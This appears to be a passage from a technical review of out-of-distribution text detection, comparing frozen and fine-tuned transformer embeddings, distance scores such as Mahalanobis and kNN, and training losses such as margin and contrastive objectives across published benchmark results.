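Uppaal and colleagues compared frozen RoBERTa with copies they fine-tuned for ten passes over the labelled data. They describe the frozen detector as "zero-shot" because none of the network's weights change. It still needs in-distribution texts to measure distances from, and the Mahalanobis score also needs their labels.

The table shows FPR95 with the Mahalanobis score. The fine-tuned model was trained with cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which falls as the probability assigned to the correct class rises.

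| ID text | OOD text | Frozen (%) | Fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 film reviews | 0.0 | 8.7 |
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE sentence pairs | 0.0 | 28.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB film reviews | 1.2 | 20.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | NewsCategory headlines | 0.0 | 23.4 |
| 20 Newsgroups | CLINC150 out-of-scope requests | 0.0 | 18.9 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 0.4 | 61.8 |

On RTE, the best of the three training objectives they tried still had an FPR95 of 24.8%, against 0% for the frozen model.

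The result reversed when the ID and OOD text came from the same dataset. In Uppaal and colleagues' test on unfamiliar NewsCategory classes, the frozen model's Mahalanobis AUROC was 55.0%, barely better than guessing, compared with 87.7% after fine-tuning with cross-entropy. (Their main table gives identical figures for another training objective, so one row may be a copying error. Their pass-by-pass results put cross-entropy at 88.7%, which leaves the conclusion unchanged.)

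With kNN, the frozen model reached 81.6% on the same headlines and the fine-tuned model reached 92.5%. Frozen embeddings therefore contain information about unfamiliar classes, but the Mahalanobis score misses most of it, possibly because headlines on new subjects lie no farther from the centre of the data than familiar ones but have fewer close neighbours.

### Background shift and semantic shift

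The reversal could be peculiar to one news dataset. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested the pattern on eight ID datasets in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who studied calibration.) Four of the tests involve background shift and use two pairs of datasets: short and long film reviews, and tweets and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. Each dataset in a pair serves once as ID and once as OOD. In the other four tests, the OOD data are held-out classes of news story or unsupported requests to an assistant.

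The table gives FPR95 (which Chen and colleagues call FAR95) for the Mahalanobis score, averaged over five training runs of RoBERTa-base. The last column gives results for GNOME, their method for combining scores from the frozen and fine-tuned models.

| ID text | OOD text | Frozen (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | GNOME (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 0.0 | 91.3 | 0.0 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 1.5 | 47.8 | 8.2 |
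| Tweets | Wikipedia comments | 44.4 | 88.5 | 53.4 |
| Wikipedia comments | Tweets | 73.7 | 96.3 | 85.9 |
| **Mean, background shift** | | 29.9 | 81.0 | 36.9 |
| NewsCategory | Other classes | 90.1 | 58.2 | 64.8 |
| AGNews | Other classes | 87.6 | 64.1 | 63.3 |
| ROSTD | Unsupported requests | 31.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| CLINC150 | Unsupported requests | 73.3 | 12.3 | 14.9 |
| **Mean, semantic shift** | | 70.7 | 33.9 | 36.1 |

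Fine-tuning made detection worse in all four tests of background shift and better in all four tests of semantic shift. This largely resolves the contradiction between the two lines of research, because Podolskiy and colleagues tested unsupported intents, for which fine-tuning helps, while most of Uppaal and colleagues' tests used text from another domain.

Results varied widely around these averages. The frozen model was nearly perfect on film reviews but accepted 44% of the Wikipedia comments and 74% of the tweets. Film reviews are an easy case because the two datasets differ so much in length, averaging 19 and 230 tokens. Fine-tuning helped with news stories, but the fine-tuned model still accepted more than half of those from unfamiliar classes.

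Worse detection under background shift matters more when the classifier also fails on the shifted text. Chen and colleagues argue that accuracy tends to fall significantly, so a system should reject such text when mistakes would do serious harm. But accuracy did not fall much when Arora and colleagues moved from short film reviews to long ones, and in such cases a detector that accepts the shifted text does little harm.

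### How fine-tuning rearranges the embeddings

Uppaal and colleagues attribute the difference to how the embeddings cluster. In the frozen model, all the newsgroup posts form one cluster, and texts from other datasets form their own clusters. Fine-tuning splits the newsgroup cluster into one cluster per class. The fine-tuned network then places a text from another domain among the class clusters that the text most resembles.

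Before fine-tuning, they measured an average angle of only 1.5 degrees between the class means for 20 Newsgroups, while a typical post was 4.3 degrees from the mean of its own class, so the classes overlapped almost completely. After one pass of training, the class means were about 91 degrees apart and a typical post was about 20 degrees from its own class mean.

A simplified example shows how the same change can help with one shift and hurt with the other. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, one for style and one for subject, each with a variance of 1 within a class. In the frozen model, two newsgroup classes both have a mean style of 0, and their mean subjects are −0.5 and 0.5. A photo caption at style 8 and subject 0 has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 64.25 from either mean, so it is easy to detect. A newsgroup post on an unfamiliar subject, at style 0 and subject 2, has a squared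 distance of only 2.25 from the nearer mean, which is normal for an ID text.

Suppose fine-tuning then moves the class means to subject −10 and 10 and removes most of the difference in style. The caption might now be at style 1 and subject 9, with a score of 2, so the detector would miss it. The post on the unfamiliar subject might be at style 0 and subject 3, with a score of 49, so the detector would flag it.

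For detection to get worse, fine-tuning must reduce the difference between domains relative to the variation within the ID texts. Just shrinking the style coordinate would not be enough, because the Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance of the ID texts, which would shrink too.

One of Uppaal and colleagues' measurements fits their explanation less well. They calculated how much farther, in degrees, OOD texts were from the nearest class mean than ID texts were. For newsgroup posts and RTE, this gap grew from 26.6 degrees after one pass to 29.7 after ten, yet Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 96.1% to 94.5%. The average OOD text was therefore not moving closer to the classes, but a minority may have been moving into the class clusters, which would raise FPR95.

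### What the network forgets

Chen and colleagues used probing to look for the information that fine-tuning removes. Probing means training a small classifier to predict some property of a text from its embedding alone. If the classifier does well, the embedding contains information about that property in a usable form.

The two probes predicted a sentence's length and whether someone had swapped two neighbouring words. Neither property helps decide whether a film review is positive. As fine-tuning on SST-2 progressed, accuracy on film reviews rose, while both probes got worse and AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews gradually fell.

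This is what one would expect if the detector relied on general features such as length and fine-tuning discarded them. But many other things change during training, so a correlation over time does not prove that losing these two features caused the decline. A more convincing test would be to restore only the length information and see whether detection recovers.

Further training on ID text doesn't always damage detection. Xu and colleagues trained BERT further without labels, which raised AUROC from 93.3% to 98.1% with film reviews as ID text and from 76.7% to 82.1% on CLINC150. In part of this training, BERT learned to distinguish ID texts from other sentences, a task that rewards keeping information about domain, as sorting texts into classes does not.

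Uppaal and colleagues' results also suggest that fine-tuning with labels harms detection. In one method, they first trained RoBERTa to predict hidden words in the newsgroup posts, then fine-tuned it with labels. The extra training did not prevent the harm: FPR95 on RTE was 35.2%, worse than the 28.5% from fine-tuning with labels alone.

### Stopping early

If detection gets worse during fine-tuning, developers could stop training sooner. The table shows how this would affect the results in Uppaal and colleagues' tests with cross-entropy and the Mahalanobis score.

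| ID and OOD text | FPR95, frozen (%) | FPR95, one pass (%) | FPR95, ten passes (%) | Accuracy, one pass (%) | Accuracy, ten passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, RTE | 0.0 | 22.1 | 28.5 | 79.1 | 85.8 |
| IMDB, SST-2 | 0.4 | 25.4 | 61.8 | 93.8 | 93.9 |
| NewsCategory, other classes | 93.9 | 62.6 | 47.9 | 74.5 | 89.0 |

Early stopping is clearly a good choice for the film reviews, because one pass gives nearly all the accuracy and avoids more than half of the loss in detection. It is a poor choice for the newsgroup posts, because it lowers accuracy by almost seven points and most of the loss in detection has already happened by then. For unfamiliar news classes, stopping early makes both accuracy and detection worse.

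The best stopping point also depends on the score. On the news data, kNN reached its highest AUROC, 93.4%, after three passes and then changed little, while the Mahalanobis score was still improving later in training. A developer who doesn't know which shift to expect can't choose the stopping point from ID data alone.

### Limiting how much the network changes

Linear probing avoids the damage completely by training only the classification layer. However, Uppaal and colleagues found that it reached only about 61% accuracy on 20 Newsgroups after 100 passes, compared with 86% after ten passes of full fine-tuning. The first-token embedding they used may be a poor choice for a frozen network. *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models* (Pollano, Chaudhuri and Simmons, 2023) cites a warning from BERT's developers that this vector is not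 a meaningful representation of a sentence before fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues tried three less drastic restrictions and measured mean FPR95 on their eight tests:

| Training method | Background shift (%) | Semantic shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.0 | 33.9 |
| RecAdam, an optimiser designed to reduce forgetting | 78.4 | 33.1 |
| Learning rate ten times higher for the classification layer | 76.2 | 31.6 |
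| Classification layer first, then the whole network | 60.3 | 41.6 |
| No fine-tuning | 29.9 | 70.7 |

Training the classification layer first probably helps because a layer with random weights causes large, arbitrary updates to the rest of the network. This method recovered about 40% of the loss under background shift but lost some of the gain under semantic shift. The other two methods improved detection slightly under both kinds of shift.

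These results are stronger evidence for the explanation than the probes, because the researchers deliberately changed the training. They also suggest a single embedding can't easily serve both purposes. In the same tests, a loss with an added margin between classes did better under background shift (51.7%) than any of the three restrictions.

### Combining the two scores

Since the frozen and fine-tuned models have complementary strengths, Chen and colleagues kept both. Their GNOME score is the average of the two Mahalanobis scores after putting them on a common scale:

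$$s_{\text{GNOME}}(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s_{\text{pre}}(x)-m_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_{\text{pre}}} + \frac{s_{\text{ft}}(x)-m_{\text{ft}}}{\sigma_{\text{ft}}}\right).$$

Here $s_{\text{pre}}$ and $s_{\text{ft}}$ are the scores from the frozen and fine-tuned models. The means $m$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ come from held-out ID texts, so the method needs no OOD examples. Without this scaling, whichever model produces larger distances would dominate the average. Removing the scaling raised mean FPR95 from 36.9% to 44.0% under background shift but lowered it from 36.1% to 33.3% under semantic shift.

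Across all eight tests, GNOME had a mean FPR95 of 36.5%, compared with 50.3% for the frozen model and 57.4% for the fine-tuned one. In most individual tests, though, it was slightly worse than the better of its two components. Averaging can weaken a signal that only one model provides. If the two scores were independent and standard normal for ID text, the threshold that accepts 95% of it would be about 1.64 for either score alone and 1.16 for their average. A text with scores of 2 and 0 would exceed the first threshold, but its average of 1 would fall below the second. With scores of 3 and 0, the average would be 1.5, high enough for the combined detector to catch the text too.

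The improvement comes from keeping one of the two networks frozen, not from running two networks instead of one. When Chen and colleagues summed the Mahalanobis scores of two fine-tuned models, mean FPR95 fell only from 57.4% to 56.1%, and with five models it fell to 55.4%.

GNOME also did best when the OOD text came from entirely different tasks. With SST-2 as ID text, its mean FPR95 was 26.0%, compared with 35.8% for the frozen model and 48.8% for the fine-tuned one. With 20 Newsgroups as ID text, mean FPR95 was practically zero for both GNOME and the frozen model.

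The practical drawback is a second pass through a network for every text. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) could at least avoid storing two full networks. It adds small matrices to a model and trains only those, so switching them off restores the original model. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) mentions research that uses these matrices for OOD detection.

### How general the trade-off is

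The trade-off also appeared when Chen and colleagues repeated the tests with other encoders, but the frozen models did much less well.

| Encoder | Background shift, frozen (%) | Background shift, fine-tuned (%) | Semantic shift, frozen (%) | Semantic shift, fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 60.6 | 85.1 | 75.0 | 33.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 29.9 | 81.0 | 70.7 | 33.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 58.7 | 83.3 | 83.6 | 34.6 |

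The fine-tuned models all performed about equally well, but the frozen ones differed greatly, and the larger RoBERTa was worse than the smaller one under both kinds of shift. So the near-perfect results that Uppaal and colleagues obtained with RoBERTa-base may not carry over to another encoder.

The choice of embedding also affects detection. In their main tests, Chen and colleagues used the vector of the special first token. When they instead averaged the token vectors of the first and last layers, the frozen RoBERTa-base model's mean FPR95 fell from 70.7% to 47.5% under semantic shift but rose from 29.9% to 36.0% under background shift. So more than half of the frozen model's disadvantage under semantic shift came from how they extracted its embedding. Uppaal and colleagues found that averaging made almost no difference, but they tested it only on OOD text from other datasets, where detection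 was already close to perfect.

### Scores from intermediate layers

Fine-tuning changes the upper layers of a network most, so the lower layers might preserve some of the information that the last one loses. *VI-OOD* (2024) found signs of this in a trained RoBERTa-large, which has 24 layers. MSP worked very well with the output of about the 13th layer and much worse with that of the last. Four detection scores gave similar results in the middle layers.

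The best layer for detection in a frozen network depends on the data. Xu and colleagues fitted a boundary around the embeddings from each layer. With film reviews as ID text, BERT's first-token embedding gave an AUROC of 92.7% at the top layer and 62.6% at the second layer. On CLINC150, the seventh layer was best, at 62.3%, but no layer was much better than guessing, so the ranking of the layers means little.

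Their results with RoBERTa on film reviews show the benefit of combining layers more clearly. The best single layer reached 89.8%, while Euclidean distances from all 12 layers reached 99.5%. Mahalanobis distances raised this only to 99.8%, whereas on CLINC150 most of the improvement had come from the Mahalanobis rescaling. Combining layers seems to help when the texts differ in style and source, and much less when they differ only in what the customer wants.

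### The smoothness of the changes between layers

Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, proposed a score called BLOOD that measures how smoothly a network transforms an embedding from one layer to the next. They hypothesized that training makes these transformations smooth for ID text, so that a small change in a layer's input causes only a small change in its output. Training does not encourage equally smooth transformations for OOD text.

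If $h_\ell$ is the embedding at layer $\ell$, the Jacobian matrix $J_\ell$ contains the rate at which each coordinate of $h_{\ell+1}$ changes with each coordinate of $h_\ell$. The score is the sum of the squares of all these rates:

$$\phi_\ell(x) = \sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{\partial (h_{\ell+1})_i}{\partial (h_\ell)_j}\right)^2.$$

A high value means an abrupt change and signals OOD text. With 768 dimensions, the matrix has about 590,000 entries, so Jelenić and colleagues estimate the sum of their squares. They draw random vectors $v$ and $w$ whose coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and calculate $(w^\top J_\ell v)^2$. In the expanded square, the products of different entries average to zero and only the squared entries remain, so the expected value is exactly $\phi_\ell(x)$. They average the result over 50 pairs of vectors.

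BLOOD requires the network's weights but no training data. This is useful for someone who downloads a fine-tuned classifier without its training texts and so can't compute class means or find nearest neighbours. When training data is available, the Mahalanobis score is usually better. Jelenić and colleagues tested fine-tuned RoBERTa and ELECTRA on eight ID datasets, with sentences from a varied news corpus as OOD text. The Mahalanobis score had a higher AUROC than BLOOD in 15 of the 16 comparisons.

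The ordering changed under background shift. The table gives AUROC for classifiers trained on SST-2 and tested on Yelp business reviews, and for classifiers trained on half of the 20 Newsgroups subjects and tested on the other half.

| Model and shift | BLOOD (%) | MSP (%) | Mahalanobis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, background | 62.7 | 54.3 | 59.4 |
| ELECTRA, background | 59.4 | 43.0 | 39.3 |
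| RoBERTa, semantic | 61.6 | 69.5 | 72.0 |
| ELECTRA, semantic | 62.5 | 63.2 | 64.2 |

BLOOD thus retrieves a little information about background from a fine-tuned network, but an AUROC of about 60% is too low for a useful detector. The classifiers were also more accurate on the Yelp reviews than on the film reviews they were trained on, so there was little reason to reject the Yelp reviews.

Jelenić and colleagues compared embeddings before and after fine-tuning to find out where the difference in smoothness comes from. The upper layers changed most, and the embeddings of ID texts usually changed more than those of OOD texts. For RoBERTa on the four hardest datasets, however, OOD embeddings often changed about as much or more. The researchers suggest that a difficult task forces larger adjustments, which make the network process OOD texts more abruptly.

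They tested this by making three of the hard tasks easier. When they reduced a collection of patents to two classes, BLOOD's AUROC fell from 89.5% to 79.7% for RoBERTa and from 96.7% to 71.7% for ELECTRA. MSP's AUROC rose from 70.2% to 89.7% for RoBERTa and from 78.6% to 93.2% for ELECTRA. The effect of fine-tuning on detection therefore depends on how hard the classification task is as well as on the kind of shift.

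### The shape of the attention patterns

Pollano and colleagues looked for information about a text's structure in BERT's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 sets of these weights, called attention heads, in each. For every head, the method treats the tokens as points and defines the distance between tokens $i$ and $j$ as

$$d_{ij} = 1 - \max(w_{ij}, w_{ji}),$$

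where $w_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. Strongly connected tokens are therefore close together.

The method then links pairs of tokens, starting with the closest. As links are added, separate groups merge, and loops appear and later fill in. Topological data analysis records the distance at which each group or loop appears and disappears. Pollano and colleagues summarised these records in 12 numbers per head and applied the usual distance scores to the combined list.

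Their ID data were HuffPost stories about politics and entertainment. The table gives AUROC with kNN.

| OOD text | Attention shape, frozen (%) | Attention shape, fine-tuned (%) | Embedding, frozen (%) | Embedding, fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 94.0 | 95.8 | 68.0 | 77.1 |
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 57.2 | 55.1 | 87.5 | 94.7 |
| HuffPost business stories | 52.7 | 57.0 | 58.0 | 88.4 |

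The attention features detected film reviews well both before and after fine-tuning, but performed close to chance on the other news stories. The examples that Pollano and colleagues inspected suggest why. The detector was most confident about reviews with unusual punctuation and layout, such as long rows of dots. It confused a CNN story about a dust storm with one about cuts to foreign aid, probably because both consist of short, similarly structured sentences. The embeddings erred on subject matter instead, matching film reviews to entertainment stories about films.

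Attention patterns still separated reviews from news after fine-tuning, so the network had kept some information about structure as well as class. The effect on the embeddings depended on the measure. For film reviews, fine-tuning raised kNN's AUROC from 68.0% to 77.1% but also raised its FPR95 from 87.5% to 91.6%. Pollano and colleagues describe this as a deterioration, but only FPR95 got worse.

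Fine-tuning also helped the embeddings to detect CNN and Daily Mail stories, although these came from a different dataset. The stories are similar in style to HuffPost's, but many cover new subjects. Whether fine-tuning helps seems to depend more on whether the text differs in subject or in style than on whether it comes from another dataset.

### Larger frozen models

Experiments by Barkley and colleagues suggest that the frozen embeddings of larger models capture subject matter better, which would leave less reason to fine-tune for detection. On CLINC150, the largest frozen Qwen3 model they tested reached an AUROC of 90.3%, while BERT reached 82.1% after Xu and colleagues' label-free training. On film reviews, BERT with this training was still ahead, with 98.1% against 95.1%.

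The choice of detector also mattered less with the largest model. Barkley and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis score with ReSCOPED, which trains a small network to remove artificial noise from ID embeddings and uses its output to judge whether a new embedding is locally typical. With frozen BERT, ReSCOPED was 2.4 points better than the Mahalanobis score on CLINC150 and 16.3 points worse on film reviews. With the largest Qwen3 model, the two detectors differed by no more than 0.3 points on either dataset.

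Barkley and colleagues' text experiments are too narrow to support their conclusion that strong frozen models rival or outperform methods that use fine-tuning and class labels. The fine-tuned models in their language comparison were all versions of BERT trained without class labels. In Podolskiy and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa fine-tuned on labelled intents had already reached 98.4% on CLINC150, well above the best frozen Qwen3 model. Barkley and colleagues did not fine-tune the Qwen3 models, so their results don't show whether a larger model would lose as much under background shift as RoBERTa did.

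## Experiments that change the training objective

Ordinary fine-tuning splits one cloud of ID embeddings into class clusters, which helps detection under semantic shift but hurts it under background shift. Some researchers have tried to get better clusters by changing the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Others add OOD text to the training data. Most of these experiments use the same encoder and labelled data, so a difference in detection is probably due to the new objective. The size of the difference is less certain, because each loss has its own settings and results can depend on how carefully researchers tune them.

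### Why cross-entropy stops separating classes

For a text whose correct class is $y$, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p(y \mid x)$. Its slope with respect to the correct class's logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_y} = -\big(1 - p(y \mid x)\big).$$

The slope has size 0.5 when the correct class has a probability of 0.5, but only 0.01 when the probability is 0.99, so by then the text has almost no further effect on the network. Once the classifier is confidently right about nearly all its training texts, further training barely moves their embeddings, even if each class is still spread out.

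The network can also lower the loss without improving the clusters. Apart from a constant, a logit is the product of the embedding's length, the length of the class's weight vector and the cosine of the angle between them. Doubling the length of every embedding might turn logits of 2 and 0 into 4 and 0, which raises the top probability from 0.88 to 0.98. But it also doubles the spread within each class, so the Mahalanobis scores stay the same.

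Tighter clusters help a distance score because the score divides by the variance of the ID embeddings. Suppose a class has a standard deviation of 2 in some direction, and an OOD text lies 4 units from the class mean in that direction. The direction then adds 4 to the text's squared Mahalanobis distance. If training halves the standard deviation and leaves the OOD text where it is, the direction adds 16. If training also halves the OOD text's distance from the mean, the direction still adds 4. Only experiments can show whether training pulls OOD texts in along with the ID clusters.

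### The large-margin cosine loss

Lin and Xu (2019), in *Deep Unknown Intent Detection with Margin Loss*, borrowed a loss from face recognition that addresses both weaknesses. It scales all embeddings and class weights to length 1, so the network can't lower the loss by making vectors longer. It also subtracts a margin $m$ from the cosine for the correct class. If $\theta_j$ is the angle between the embedding and the weights of class $j$, and $s$ is a fixed scale, the loss for one text is

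$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}.$$

Suppose there are two intents, and a request has a cosine of 0.8 with the correct one and 0.6 with the other. With a scale of 10 and no margin, the logits are 8 and 6, and the correct intent gets a probability of 0.88. A margin of 0.35 lowers the correct logit to 4.5 and the probability to 0.18. The size of the loss's slope with respect to that logit rises from 0.12 to 0.82, so training continues to move the embedding even though the request was already classified correctly. To get back to 0.88, the gap between the cosines has to grow from 0.2 to 0.55. With the scale of 30 that Lin and Xu used, the original cosines give a probability of 0.998 without the margin and 0.011 with it.

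They trained an LSTM this way and scored new requests with the local outlier factor (LOF). LOF compares the density of ID embeddings around a request's nearest neighbours with the density around the request itself. If those neighbours are typically 1 unit from their own nearest neighbours but 3 units from the request, the request's LOF is about 3, which suggests it is OOD.

The table gives F1 for detecting unknown intents on SNIPS and on ATIS, a set of air-travel requests with 18 intents. All four columns use LOF.

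| Share of intents known | SNIPS, cross-entropy (%) | SNIPS, margin (%) | ATIS, cross-entropy (%) | ATIS, margin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 76.0 | 79.2 | 67.3 | 69.6 |
| 50% | 69.4 | 84.1 | 61.8 | 63.4 |
| 75% | 65.8 | 78.8 | 38.9 | 39.6 |

The margin helped a lot on SNIPS, whose intents come from different domains, and very little on ATIS, whose intents are close in meaning. MSP's F1 on SNIPS was 0% with a quarter of the intents known, probably because of the threshold. Lin and Xu rejected a request if its top probability was below 0.5, but a quarter of SNIPS's seven intents is about two, and with two classes the top probability can never be below 0.5.

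*Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with BERT, and the margin loss no longer had an advantage over cross-entropy. On CLINC150, with a quarter of the intents known, F1 for the unknown class was 83.0% with cross-entropy and 75.6% with the margin loss. With three quarters known, the scores were 83.1% and 80.4%, respectively. Across four datasets and three shares of known intents, the margin loss did better in only two of the 12 comparisons. A fine-tuned transformer may already form such compact clusters that the margin loss adds little.

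That result isn't conclusive, though. Zhang, Xu and Lin (2020), two of whom had invented the margin method, also moved it to BERT in *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary*, and their version reached 87.3% on CLINC150 with a quarter of the intents known. The two versions differ by almost 12 points, which is more than most of the gains that papers in this area report.

### Contrastive losses

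A contrastive loss compares the embeddings of different texts. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021) tested two such losses in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, adding each to cross-entropy with a weight of 2.

The supervised contrastive loss rewards a high cosine similarity between texts of the same class. For text $i$ in a training batch, let $P(i)$ be the other texts of its class and $z_i$ its embedding scaled to length 1. The loss is

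$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{z_i^\top z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a \neq i} e^{z_i^\top z_a/\tau}},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ was 0.3. This is a softmax over the other texts in the batch, so it levels off just as cross-entropy does. If a text has a cosine of 0.9 with the one other text of its class and 0.1 with the one text of another class, the fraction is already 0.94, and little pressure remains to separate them further.

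The margin-based contrastive loss uses squared distances between the unscaled embeddings $h_i$. If $N(i)$ is the set of texts from other classes, its two parts are

$$L_{\text{pos}} = \sum_i \frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \lVert h_i - h_p \rVert^2,$$

$$L_{\text{neg}} = \sum_i \frac{1}{|N(i)|} \sum_{n \in N(i)} \max\big(0,\; \xi - \lVert h_i - h_n \rVert^2\big).$$

The loss is the sum of the two terms, divided by the product of the number of texts and the number of dimensions. The margin $\xi$ is the largest squared distance between any two texts of the same class in the batch, so nobody has to choose it.

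Suppose a batch has two texts of class A, embedded at 0 and 2 on a line, and two of class B, at 3 and 4. The squared distances within the classes are 4 and 1, and the margin is the larger of these, 4. Of the four pairs that mix the classes, only the texts at 2 and 3 are closer than the margin, so $L_{\text{neg}}$ pushes them apart. $L_{\text{pos}}$ pulls the texts of each class together and reaches zero only when they coincide. Training therefore continues to move the embeddings even after every text is classified correctly. Both terms would also be zero if all the texts had the same embedding, but the cross-entropy term keeps the classes from merging in this way.

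Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on SST-2, IMDB, 20 Newsgroups and TREC-10, a set of questions sorted into six types by the kind of answer expected. They took the OOD texts from datasets for other tasks, chose the training settings without using any OOD text, and averaged five runs. The table gives mean FPR95 over the four ID datasets.

| Score | Cross-entropy (%) | With supervised contrastive loss (%) | With margin-based loss (%) |
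|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 35.0 | 46.3 | 33.7 |
| Energy | 34.7 | 43.5 | 31.0 |
| Cosine similarity | 9.7 | 13.0 | 3.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 7.3 | 10.5 | 1.7 |

Changing the score from MSP to Mahalanobis reduced errors far more than changing the loss. The margin-based loss then removed about three quarters of the remaining errors, while the supervised contrastive loss made detection worse with every score. The distance measures don't explain this difference between the losses, because FPR95 with the Mahalanobis score was still only 3.0% when Zhou and colleagues used cosine distance in the margin-based loss. Classification accuracy barely changed under either loss.

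The margin-based loss also helped other encoders, lowering FPR95 from 21.5% to 8.1% for BERT-base and from 9.3% to 2.0% for RoBERTa-base.

Most of the average gain comes from SST-2. With SST-2 as ID text, FPR95 fell from 18.3% to 0.6%, while on 20 Newsgroups it fell only from 7.3% to 6.0%. The SST-2 baseline may also have been unusually weak, because Zhou and colleagues estimated the covariance from the dataset's 872 validation texts, which are too few to estimate the variance in all 1,024 dimensions of RoBERTa-large's embeddings.

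Near-OOD text was much harder to detect. When Zhou and colleagues held out one class of a dataset and treated it as OOD, the margin-based loss raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC from 75.5% to 76.6% on TREC-10 and from 77.2% to 78.5% on 20 Newsgroups. However, FPR95 on TREC-10 got worse, rising from 56.1% to 61.3%.

### Independent tests of the contrastive losses

Three other groups tested both losses on RoBERTa-base. *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023), from one of these groups, included film reviews and Yelp business reviews, using each in turn as ID text. The table gives FPR95 with the Mahalanobis score, averaged where a test has several parts.

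| Study and test | Cross-entropy (%) | Supervised contrastive (%) | Margin-based (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uppaal and colleagues, newsgroup posts against seven other datasets | 19.2 | 18.5 | 15.5 |
| Chen and colleagues, background shift | 81.0 | 82.6 | 51.7 |
| Kim and colleagues, film and business reviews | 72.6 | 76.9 | 38.6 |
| Chen and colleagues, semantic shift | 33.9 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| Kim and colleagues, CLINC150 | 12.7 | 13.9 | 11.2 |
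| Kim and colleagues, unfamiliar news classes | 68.7 | 67.8 | 66.2 |

The supervised contrastive loss made little difference on far-OOD text, perhaps because it did not tighten the clusters. Uppaal and colleagues found that after one pass over the newsgroup posts, a typical post was 22 degrees from its class mean with the contrastive loss and 20 degrees with cross-entropy alone.

On IMDB, the loss moved the two class means to 136 degrees apart, compared with 87 degrees for cross-entropy. Yet after ten passes, FPR95 for short film reviews was 80.0%, worse than the 61.8% with cross-entropy. Moving the classes further apart doesn't help detection if the model places the shifted texts within those classes.

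The margin-based loss greatly improved detection under background shift in two independent studies, which is good evidence that the effect is real. Its effect under semantic shift is small and inconsistent. It raised FPR95 by almost four points in Chen and colleagues' tests, while Kim and colleagues found slight improvements. Even under background shift, it recovers only part of the performance that fine-tuning removes, since the frozen model had a lower FPR95 of 29.9%.

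Nobody has established why a loss designed to separate classes helps most when ID and OOD texts share the same classes. The loss may pull the representations of ID texts closer together without pulling in those of texts in another style as much.

The benefit also depends on the detection score. Uppaal and colleagues found that kNN did much worse with the margin-based loss than with cross-entropy, with a mean FPR95 of 61.3% compared with 28.1% on the seven datasets. The useful signal may lie in low-variance directions, which kNN doesn't magnify.

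### Nearest-neighbour contrastive learning

The losses described so far pull all the texts of a class towards one place. Zhou, Liu and Qiu (2022), in *KNN-Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Domain Intent Classification*, object that this assumes no OOD intent falls inside the resulting region. Customers might check a balance by asking "how much money do I have" or "am I overdrawn". If training forces both phrasings into one region, an unsupported question about overdraft fees could land between them. Their loss therefore pulls each text only towards its nearest neighbours of the same class, so the texts of one intent can stay in several separate groups.

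In their experiments on four public datasets, the method improved both out-of-distribution detection and the classification of known intents. In tests by Kim and colleagues, however, its FPR95 on CLINC150 was at least 19.3%, while ordinary fine-tuning with the Mahalanobis score reached 12.7%. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the loss, because Kim and colleagues followed the original method in scoring texts with LOF and did not report results for the same loss with the Mahalanobis score.

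Keeping variety within a class may be more useful for sorting OOD requests into new intents than for detecting them, because sorting is harder when embeddings fit the known intents too closely. *Watch the Neighbors* (Mou, He and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar loss to prepare a network for this sorting task.

### Learned decision boundaries

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with cross-entropy, then learned a ball-shaped boundary around the mean $c_k$ of each intent's embeddings without changing the classifier's training. A request outside every ball counts as unknown. *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection* (2022) explains that a ball accepts much less of the surrounding space than a flat boundary, which accepts everything on one side.

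The radius $\Delta_k$ of each ball involves a trade-off, since a larger ball accepts more valid requests and more unknown ones. Zhang and colleagues chose it by minimising

$$L = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big|\, \lVert z_i - c_{y_i} \rVert - \Delta_{y_i} \Big|.$$

A training text outside its ball pushes the radius up, and one inside pushes it down by the same amount, so the radius settles at the median distance from the center. For five texts at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the radius would be 3.

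A ball of median radius leaves out about half of an intent's training texts, but the balls must have accepted many more than half of the valid test requests. Rejecting half would limit F1 for a known intent to 67%, and Zhang and colleagues report 88.6% on CLINC150 with three quarters of the intents known. One possible reason is that networks such as BERT normally train with dropout, a form of random noise that could scatter embeddings more during training than in use. Performance fell when Zhang and colleagues made the balls larger or smaller than the learned size.

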